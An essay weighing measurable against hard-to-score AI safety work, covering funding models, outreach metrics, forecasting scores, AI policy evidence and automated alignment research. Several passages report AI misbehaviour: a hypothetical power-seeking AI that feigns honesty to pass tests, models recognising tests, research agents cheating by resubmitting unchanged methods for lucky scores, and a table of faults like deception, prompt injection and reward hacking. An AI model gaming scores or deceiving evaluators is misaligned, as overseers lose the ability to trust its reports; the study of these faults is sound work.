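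Critics can answer that hard-to-score projects vary more in value. Most briefings for regulators change nothing, for example, but one might lead to a law that prevents a disaster. If the standard deviation for such projects is 6, the adjusted value of the second project is 7.5 and it ranks first again. It ranks first whenever the standard deviation is above about 3.3. If the typical briefing achieves so little that the average for such projects is 0, a standard deviation of 6 still gives an adjusted value of 6.9.

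So the dispute is partly about how widely hard-to-score projects vary in value, which a funder could try to learn from earlier grants. Without that evidence, a funder can justify almost any favourite project by assuming the variation is wide enough.

In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats uncertainty as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. The formula does not correct for such optimism, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. If optimism had added 4 units to the estimate of 10, the adjusted value would fall from 7.5 to 4.8, below that of the measurable project.

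Neither correction justifies rejecting hard-to-score work without looking further. With the original standard deviation of 2, suppose a month of interviews reduced the error on the second project from 4 to 2 while the estimate stayed at 10. Its adjusted value would rise from 3.6 to 6, enough to beat the measurable project. The interviews might instead lower the estimate, which would help the funder avoid a bad grant.

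### When the score improves and the goal does not

A rising score is evidence of tractability only if the work is also getting closer to its goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team improved its reconstruction scores for months without making its tools clearly more useful. In the example of 100 problems, suppose a funder had called 12 of the measurable problems tractable because their scores were rising, but for half of them the gains had nothing to do with the goal. Only 21% of measurable problems would then be tractable, and hard-to-score work would have to be 1.9 times as valuable, rather than 3.9 times, to be equally worth funding.

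Karnofsky accepts that a model trained to cheat less may just have become better at hiding it. He thinks today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on how much cheating they could be missing. But he also describes an AI system that wants power and does best by being helpful and honest until people have put it in charge of almost everything, so a test that counts misbehaviour would give it a perfect score.

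*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) contains a similar warning. According to the essay, it is encouraging that models show little sign of scheming, because this lets people use some models to monitor others. If models did begin to scheme, people would most need a reliable metric for alignment, but the models' awareness of their situation would make alignment hard even to measure.

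Leike expects difficulties even if models don't scheme. Once researchers can no longer understand what a model is doing, he writes, improving it will be like trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and only partly trust. Another essay from within Anthropic, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Despite good scores on today's models, these researchers are not persuaded that the main problem is behind them.

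Leike also reports that a kind of misbehaviour Anthropic calls agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero after simple changes to training. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. The earlier figure may still have been right, since it came from a test of different situations.

Defenders of measurable work can answer that people whose work is hard to score also rely on proxies, often without noticing. Karnofsky sometimes sees colleagues excited by events in AI and wonders whether they think the risk is falling or are just pleased that more people agree with them. A campaigner who counts supporters may be no closer to reducing risk than an engineer who counts refusals, and has fewer ways to check.

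Researchers can also check one measure against another. Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate how much their good behaviour depended on recognising tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, it identified a set of training data that was causing much of this recognition and removed it. The finished model recognised tests less often and was less misaligned. Cross-checking works well against ordinary measurement mistakes, but less well against a system that can fool both measures, which is the case that worries Karnofsky most.

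### Instruments that somebody had to build

Some problems are measurable only because people put work into developing ways to measure them. *Race to the top benchmarks for AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes benchmarks as common in most of machine learning but still rare in safety. By 2026, Yu and colleagues had found 210 safety benchmarks to review. Many people had spent time building tests in the meantime, but the underlying problems had not become simpler.

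Designing a benchmark is harder than it looks. Hendrycks and Woodside think most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague idea into something a test can score, and they recommend getting to know the researchers who will use a benchmark before designing it. Even good designers may not know why their test works. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had unusually many categories. This made it harder to raise a score by exploiting quirks of the test, but nobody clearly understood that until about a decade later.

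Karnofsky applied this point to grants in "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay. Good evidence usually takes a sustained and well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who demands it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored and paid for. In the same year, Karnofsky (2016) listed the importance of metrics and feedback loops among the subjects on which his thinking had changed.

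The absence of a measure is evidence of intractability only if somebody has tried to build one. If nobody has tried, the chance that a problem is tractable in the calculation with 100 problems stays at the original 20% instead of falling to 11%. Measurable problems are still more likely to be tractable, at 43%, but hard-to-score work now has to be only 2.1 times as valuable to be equally worthwhile.

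Alignment illustrates the danger of judging tractability too early. In 2016, a funder who supported only measurable problems would have avoided alignment. By 2025, researchers could train models to misbehave and test ways to detect or correct the misbehaviour, mostly because AI had become more capable. People who had spent years on the subject were in a good position to use the new methods. Defenders of funding only measurable problems can point out that this doesn't show the early theorising was useful, and Karnofsky himself expected little from it. On that view, the funder would have lost little by waiting until good tests were possible.

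Defenders also answer that people who believe in a hard-to-score problem should build a way to measure it. If several competent groups try and fail, the estimated chance that the problem is tractable should move back towards 11%. But a critic can fairly ask who will fund the attempt, since a funder who avoids unmeasured work may also avoid paying to find out whether anyone could measure it.

### Crowded problems

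Feedback attracts researchers, so measurable problems may already receive most of the available money. If they receive ten times as much funding per problem, as in the earlier example of benchmark research and agreement verification, that outweighs their 3.9-to-1 advantage in tractability, and an extra dollar is about 2.6 times as valuable when spent on hard-to-score work. An extra dollar is equally valuable in either area when measurable problems receive 3.9 times as much funding per problem.

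Rough estimates from 2025 of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in the field do not suggest a gap that large. But both groups include work that is easy to measure and work that is hard to measure, and a single popular benchmark may have far more people working on it than a useful idea for whistleblower protection. Critics would need figures for particular problems to show that crowding reverses the ranking.

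Karnofsky's interview gives defenders of measurable work a reason to doubt that such work already has enough people. He lists 39 technical and non-technical projects he would like to see, and suspects he knows only a small fraction of the opportunities. If good projects with clear goals still lack people, the value of extra effort may fall more slowly than the formula assumes. Researchers on a shared benchmark can also build on each other's results, so early growth in a field may make each newcomer more useful.

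Neglect can also be a warning. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that a funder who understands a subject only shallowly may end up with projects that others rejected for good reasons. His solution was to rely on people who know the subject and its other funders well enough to tell an overlooked idea from a bad one.

### Bets on rare successes

"Hits-based Giving" also contains the best-known argument for accepting weak evidence and frequent failure. Suppose one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. On average, each prevents 500, so a funder who wants to do the most good should value them equally. A few successes can make up for all the failures if they are large enough, as they do in venture capital.

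Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and by some accounts saved more than a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick, who paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other funders avoided the subject. Karnofsky acknowledges the risk of survivorship bias, since people remember the bets that paid off. He replies that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of the prominent philanthropists in their fields even before the grants, so he did not pick them from thousands.

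These cases are better evidence for taking risks than for funding work that nobody can measure. McCormick could not know in advance that the research would succeed, but once there was a pill, doctors could test whether it prevented pregnancy. Farmers could likewise weigh their harvests. A grant that is unlikely to succeed can still produce a success that everyone recognises. Another of Karnofsky's examples, the American conservative legal movement, is closer to the work that critics of metrics have in mind. Its donors spent years trying to change how lawyers thought and could not predict whether they would succeed.

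Coefficient Giving's more recent successes also include both work that is easy to measure and work that is not. The funder began supporting David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also funded campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Both bets were risky, but other people can test a protein or count pledges. The outcome of efforts to reform local housing rules was harder to predict, and the early activists' influence was harder to judge, but the movement later won legal changes in California and New York City. Coefficient Giving also lists bets that have not succeeded, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, which mostly failed to secure the proposed government funding.

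The funder now tries to support only work with clear goals and "legible outputs", and it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. This policy still leaves room for long shots, but it disadvantages a philosopher who can't yet say what a good answer would look like, even if she might eventually change how everyone understands the problem.

The 2016 essay also describes Karnofsky's fear that staff would avoid good grants because they expected trouble justifying them in public. Open Philanthropy responded by having staff argue for a grant in an internal document and having other people write the public version after the main decision. A similar separation might help any funder that wants to publish metrics without basing every grant decision on them.

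### Claims of hidden value

The defenders' strongest reply concerns work whose value nobody could ever check. A theorist might say that her research will matter in fifteen years, that only a few people can understand it, and that funders neglect it for these reasons. She may be right, but a theorist who was getting nowhere could say the same things. If no result would count against her claim, it gives a funder no reason to choose her over the other theorist.

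Karnofsky acknowledged much of this problem in 2016, when he wrote that the ideal hits-based grant would look to many outsiders like an overconfident bet based on thin evidence by a closed group of friends, and that there would be a real risk that the outsiders were right. He did not want Open Philanthropy to avoid every conflict of interest, because the people best able to judge an unusual idea often know each other socially. He asked staff to disclose such ties, look for the best counter-arguments and be open about their doubts. These habits should help, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff practise them well.

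Expert judgement is an imperfect substitute for a score. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with an expected 77.5% if both had chosen at random. Reviewers in AI safety have an additional handicap because the catastrophe they hope to prevent has not happened, so they cannot ask the people it would affect whether the work is helping, as a charity for homeless people can ask its clients.

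However, checking a claim does not always require a score for each project. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and later compare the forecasts with what happened. A funder can also judge a whole collection of grants. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often hits-based giving succeeds and offered $1,500 for someone to carry it out.

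Such a study would take a long time, because it would have to cover many grants. *Hits or misses based giving*, a critical essay on hits-based giving, illustrates the approach with 100 projects of which three or four succeed. If a funder's true success rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no successes is 54% after 20 grants and 5% after 100. So after 20 grants, a good funder would often look the same as one whose projects never succeed, but 100 failures in a row would be hard to attribute to bad luck. Counting successes also requires recognising them, which is much easier for a vaccine than for a prevented disaster.

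## Whether institutional and epistemic work can be scored

Most institutional and epistemic work is hard to score because its results come late, many people contribute to them, and nobody can see what would have happened without the grant. A prevented disaster is the extreme case of this problem. Several people have tried to score such work anyway.

### From a grant to a law

Suppose a funder gives a policy group $500,000 to promote a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. The group publishes a proposal in the first year, and in the second year a senator's aide copies two paragraphs of it into a bill. Four other groups lobby for similar rules. Then an AI accident makes the news, and the bill passes in the third year. In the sixth year, a company reports a near miss and the regulator makes it fix the fault.

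| Step | What the funder can check | What the funder cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to bill | The wording matches | Whether the aide would have borrowed equally good wording elsewhere |
| Bill to law | Congress passed it | Whether the accident alone would have been enough |
| Law to report | The regulator received a report | Whether the company would have come forward voluntarily |
| Report to safety | The company fixed the fault | Whether the fault would ever have hurt anyone |

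The outcome of a vote is especially hard to attribute to one group. If a grant to the group raised the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 60%, the funder would still see only that the bill passed. To have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, a researcher would need nearly 400 similar bills that had the group's help and nearly 400 that did not. Dividing the credit among groups is just as hard. If the bill needed all five groups, each can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without its work, and giving each group full credit on that basis would add up to 500%.

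The last step is even harder to score. If the law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of going ten years without one rises from 90% to 95%. A funder who started out 50% confident that the law has this effect would be only 51% confident after a decade without a catastrophe.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

Public communication at least leaves a record of its audience. In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to do for AI safety what the evaluator GiveWell does for health charities. Austin Chen is at Manifund, a funding platform that has backed AI safety videos, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants there. They started with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get, though they hope to compare lobbying and research in the same way later. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

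quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 stands for a random person in the world. Qf is how well a video conveys its message, compared with a typical video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how closely the message matches what the scorer wants people to hear.

Abramovitch collected views and video lengths with a script and assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video, unless the creator sent better data. He counted creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar of YouTube advertising would buy about 8 minutes, before adjusting for quality. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, ranked highest.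 Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth, because it had spent about $4.4 million.

The ranking changes with the unit of measurement. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a reader recalculated the ranking without the quality weights. The last column below is the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar.

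| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 10 |

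Creators also disputed the data. Trazzi calculated that his TikTok clips had earned 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, not 18, even using Abramovitch's higher figure for his costs. Miles wrote that the estimate had overstated his funding and left out his videos on another channel, and so understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Someone suggested in reply that the cost figure was supposed to cover pay he had given up. The error would then be about fourfold, still enough to change his rank.

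The quality weights matter as much as the data. Miles's channel had a combined weight of 12, and Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, had 0.2, though Trazzi himself put it at 2.7. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and Miles was the first name they gave. He found most of these people at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, and he accepts that this biased the sample. He invites readers to enter their own weights, which makes the judgement visible but leaves a donor without a single answer.

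Even perfect data on viewer-minutes would measure only attention. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity distributes, rather than the cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi preferred to count actions. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. It got about 80,000 views and led to some 2,000 emails. A Rational Animations video with the same campaign group got 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understands it, led to far fewer emails. Counting emails, however, favours videos that ask for immediate action. Miles's videos led a few people into careers in AI safety, an effect that can take years to show.

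The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers, tries to measure whether they change readers' beliefs. Its founder estimates from surveys that 22% of readers lastingly changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence. Multiplying that share by circulation gives 1.8 million people, though the founder concedes that the audience figures may be too high.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity behind AI in Context, later published its own costs. Its first long video cost about $0.11 per hour of viewing and its second $0.39. The charity guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On that guess, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between $0.33 and $33 with the first video. The charity's video lead wrote that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much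 impact it was having.

Abramovitch did not want his estimates to cause large shifts in funding, and worried slightly about Goodhart's law. But such numbers are useful for raising money. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* opens its case for a three-month programme with an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, and presents it as the return on each dollar invested. Twenty newcomers could do much worse than established channels, since the estimates leave out most of the people who tried and gave up.

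### Targets agreed before the grant

In August 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that AI governance needs better monitoring more than almost any other cause. The adviser distinguishes monitoring, which tracks whether a project did what it planned, from evaluation, which measures what difference it made. Evaluating policy work is very hard, but monitoring it is routine. The adviser's firm sells help with monitoring, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the examples are still useful evidence. In one, a group told a donor that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only 20% had been even partially put into practice.

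Four out of 20 might be a good result. A single recommendation that would otherwise have failed could justify the grant, while four that a ministry was about to adopt anyway could be worth nothing. The adviser objects that the group reported an output, the number of recommendations, when the donor needed an outcome. Donors do seem to lack such information. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors who had chosen well-paid jobs so they could donate could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

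The adviser's remedy is to agree on a handful of targets in writing before the money goes out. The group puts a probability on each, and once a year it reports which ones it met and which it missed. This should take about half a day. In 2025 a climate advocacy group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a federal loan subsidy, a 60% chance of keeping tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 65% chance of seeing Congress pass a permitting reform. Probabilities make it harder to impress a donor with goals nobody expects to reach. They also show when a group has set only targets it is 95% sure to meet.

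Forecasts do not solve the attribution problem. If the tax credits had a 60% chance of surviving with the group's work and a 55% chance without it, their survival would be weak evidence that the group made a difference. A donor could also ask the group to estimate the chance without its work, but the group has an obvious incentive to understate it. Better evidence might come from people with less at stake. The adviser recommends checking whether a law borrows a group's wording and calling congressional staff to ask how much influence the group had.

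### What forecasting scores leave out

The group's probabilities are forecasts, so a donor can score them. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, rewards honesty. A group that privately gives a target a 25% chance can expect a score of 0.19 if it reports 25%, and a worse score of 0.31 if it reports 60% to impress the donor. It may still exaggerate, because it receives the grant before its forecasts are scored.

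Forecasters can get a good average score by answering easy questions. Someone who forecasts only whether large companies will still exist next month will look better than someone who forecasts the outcome of close votes. Comparing people on the same questions removes this advantage, but then whoever picks the questions decides what counts as skill.

Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. If the accident happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which are almost equally bad, although one of them underestimated the danger tenfold. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly:

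log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

If the accident happens, the careful forecaster now scores 4.6 and the complacent one 6.9, where lower is better. But 99 times in 100 the accident does not happen, and then the complacent forecaster does slightly better on either measure. We would need a great many such questions to tell the two forecasters apart, and there are not enough of them about catastrophic risk.

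Neither score measures whether a forecast was useful. An analyst might warn an AI company of an 80% chance that spies will steal its model this year. If the company then improves its security and nobody steals the model, the analyst gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though the warning may have been the most valuable forecast of the year. Forecasts of events nobody can influence avoid this penalty, but they can't help anyone prevent harm. This may be one reason good metrics did not save Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund.

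### The argument over a rationality workshop

Teaching people to reason well is harder to score than forecasting. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), a list of one round's grants, recommends $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which tries to help promising people reason more effectively and find important work. The fund did not pay this sum, though it had given CFAR the same amount in an earlier round. The recommendation led to an argument about how far CFAR should make itself legible to outsiders.

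The fund manager who defended the recommendation thought that pressure to be legible had badly damaged American public schools. The manager believed that most of a school system's value comes from a few exceptional results, and that standard curricula and tests had removed much of the variation that produces them. The manager expected similar pressure to harm CFAR.

A critic agreed about the damage to schools, but did not think exceptional results were the right main standard for judging them. The critic also thought CFAR ran less risk, because it shared many of its funders' goals and served a narrower audience. It could explain what it taught and why, publish attendance figures and keep a list of lessons learned, without trying to increase any of these numbers. The manager replied that CFAR had already done at least this much, for example by publishing a sample timetable and a count of 1,045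 alumni, but agreed that this was not enough.

Both sides therefore wanted CFAR to be more legible than it was. The critic was more convincing about harm, since nobody explained how publishing attendance would make the teaching worse. The manager was right that the available figures settle little, because a count of alumni doesn't measure whether they reason better, which is what a funder wants to know. CFAR could test that by choosing at random among qualified applicants and, a year later, comparing those it admitted with those it didn't. But if the programme's value comes from one participant in 200, a trial with 100 participants would have a 61% chance of including no such person. It could detect a modest average benefit and still miss the rare successes the manager cared about most.

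### Natsios on foreign aid

Foreign aid agencies have had this argument for much longer. Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, draws on his time running USAID, the American aid agency. He argues that the programmes people can measure most easily and precisely are the least transformational, and vice versa. He calls this a central principle of development theory and accuses the "counter-bureaucracy", the compliance side of the agency, of ignoring it. Demands for information also took staff away from running programmes.

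Some transformational programs are hard to measure, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. An agency can count the children it vaccinated last month, while a health ministry that can run its own clinics may take fifteen years to build and owe its success to many people. The Green Revolution, however, was both transformational and easy to measure. The claim also becomes nearly true by definition if "transformational" means changing institutions, because institutions are hard to measure.

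Some later support for the claim comes from people who have done aid work. The Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) repeats it as something that aid officers quickly learn in the field. These officers see programmes up close, but they also have to fill in the forms, which may bias them against measurement. The column also doesn't count the measurable programmes that succeeded or the unmeasurable ones that failed. It is weak evidence for a rule about aid in general, and even weaker evidence for one about AI safety.

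Natsios still wants agencies to evaluate their work. According to Devpolicy's *USAID*, he recommends a different evaluation method for each of three kinds of work: delivering services, building institutions and reforming policy. He would also stop judging the aid programme by how fast it spends its money. In AI safety, matching the method to the work would mean judging a benchmark by its validity and a verification project by, for example, whether inspectors from rival countries accept its design.

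### How much evidence a law needs

Governments face the same problem when they decide which dangers to regulate. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. They call for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is sensible, because if a search engine already gives criminals the same help, restricting a chatbot creates burdens without making anyone safer. The paper also calls for lists of risks and possible interventions, and a blueprint for matching policies to different conditions.

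Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to study. Researchers can easily notice when a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. The same model may still subtly associate some groups with worse traits, which is harder to detect and causes harm across millions of conversations. A regulator who waits for strong evidence will act on the insults first and may never address the subtler bias.

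They add that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could later appear in court. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

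Their answer is to treat the two main kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay them. Process rules limit how developers work, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents or document their safety tests. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance is a reason to pass these rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. A simple condition shows why the cost of a rule matters:

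act if p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm the rule would prevent if the danger is real, and C is the cost of the rule. With p at 10% and H at 100, a registration duty costing 1 is well worth having and a ban costing 50 is not. Requiring 90% certainty before passing any rule would block both.

Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, so they could accept the registration duty. Casper and colleagues note that the earlier article calls for a registry and incident reporting but gives regulators no particular role in either. They find its research goals too vague to use, and worry that opponents of regulation could cite such goals to justify delay. The two positions are closer than the tone suggests, and differ mainly on whether governments should require disclosure now.

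Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Casper and colleagues' own historical evidence is selective. They compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industry asked for more research and the danger was real. A fair test of whether governments should act early would also include false alarms.

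They list 15 process measures, including whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom one. They consider the burden light, partly because leading developers had already promised to take some of the most demanding measures. Each report may take little work, but Natsios's experience suggests that a regulator that collects 15 kinds of document from every developer can end up with staff who check that the forms are complete and have no time to read them.

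### Learning from results and paying for them

A funder can use the same numbers to learn what works or to decide whom to pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, only the second use draws effort away from unscored tasks. The fund manager's worry about schools is mostly about this second use, as is the fear that creators will pad their videos to collect more minutes. A creator who looks at viewing figures only to find out where people lose interest has no reason to pad.

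Other criticisms apply to both uses. Bad data will mislead both a creator who wants to improve and a donor who wants to rank channels. Natsios's staff lost time to reporting whether or not anyone rewarded the results. Without a comparison case, neither a policy group nor its funder can learn whether the group's lobbying works.

The adviser's monitoring plan mixes the two purposes. The adviser says that donors should use the results in later decisions and that groups whose wording ends up in law deserve more money, but also that a donor can reasonably keep funding a group that missed every target, because difficult work often fails. If the climate group's three probabilities were accurate and the outcomes were independent, it would miss all three targets about 10% of the time. A donor who dropped every group that missed all its targets in a year would lose about one in ten honest groups with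 similar odds, and the rest would learn to choose safer targets.

A donor can pool results for 50 targets from many groups and check whether outcomes the groups called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, without punishing anyone for a single miss. The donor could also assign someone who does not decide on renewals to collect the reports. But a small group that has just reported its third year of failures will expect those failures to affect its next grant, even if the donor has promised otherwise.

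## AI systems that do the research that can be scored

AI systems now carry out some safety research, and they depend on scores even more than people do. An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a long task on its own, can repeatedly try a training method, see the score and adjust the method. Scoring 150 methods takes about three days if a computer needs half an hour for each, but 300 working days if an expert needs two days for each. So even an agent that was equally good at every kind of research would get much more done on problems that a computer can score.

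*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced faults such as political bias in language models. A larger test followed in August.

### Ten faults and five agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which agents tried to reduce ten known faults.

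| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that uses a trick to get past its rules |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
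| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on test questions, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

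The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. Because this mean multiplies the results together before taking the root, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test.

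The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, so success depended on people having built several good tests for each fault.

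Anthropic's public summary says the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper's appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but its check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

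Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, who had worked in the field for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding processors. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an idea that took the full eight hours.

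Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average. But it also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed some 60% to 70% of the gap. The agents also had about 150 attempts at each fault. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

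The agents did no better when they started from one of the researchers' ideas. But all the agents had read the published literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet had been working to improve results on that same audit, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

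The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which is fairer because agents have no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

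### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on questions from two unpublished papers. One was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS.

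The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with people stepping in to fix one software bug. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. David Africa, one of the graders, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

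AI reviewers repeatedly judged the agents' drafts too weak to accept, and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. But the reviewers listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The agents could see from a rejection that their current approach was not good enough, but they had no benchmark to show which of two approaches worked better.

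The contrast with Anthropic's study suggests that the missing score matters, but it may not explain the whole difference. An agent in that study succeeded if it improved a small model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. They did not give human researchers the same six days, and the original authors had spent months on their questions. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on the one question it attempted. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

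### What people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why automation might advance unevenly in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that developers can automate a task much more easily if they can tell whether an AI system has done it well, because they can then train the system on that judgement or keep adjusting it until the work improves.

He calls the easiest research to judge "number go up", because the main question is whether a metric improved. The Anthropic study is a clear example. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was useful and what it means, but further experiments or mathematics can correct them. He puts most empirical alignment research here and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, long-range forecasting and overall plans for making AI safe,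 can't be checked this way by the time people need to judge it, so they must rely on thinking and arguing. People have a poor record of agreeing on such subjects, so an AI system could learn to produce wrong arguments that appeal to its judges.

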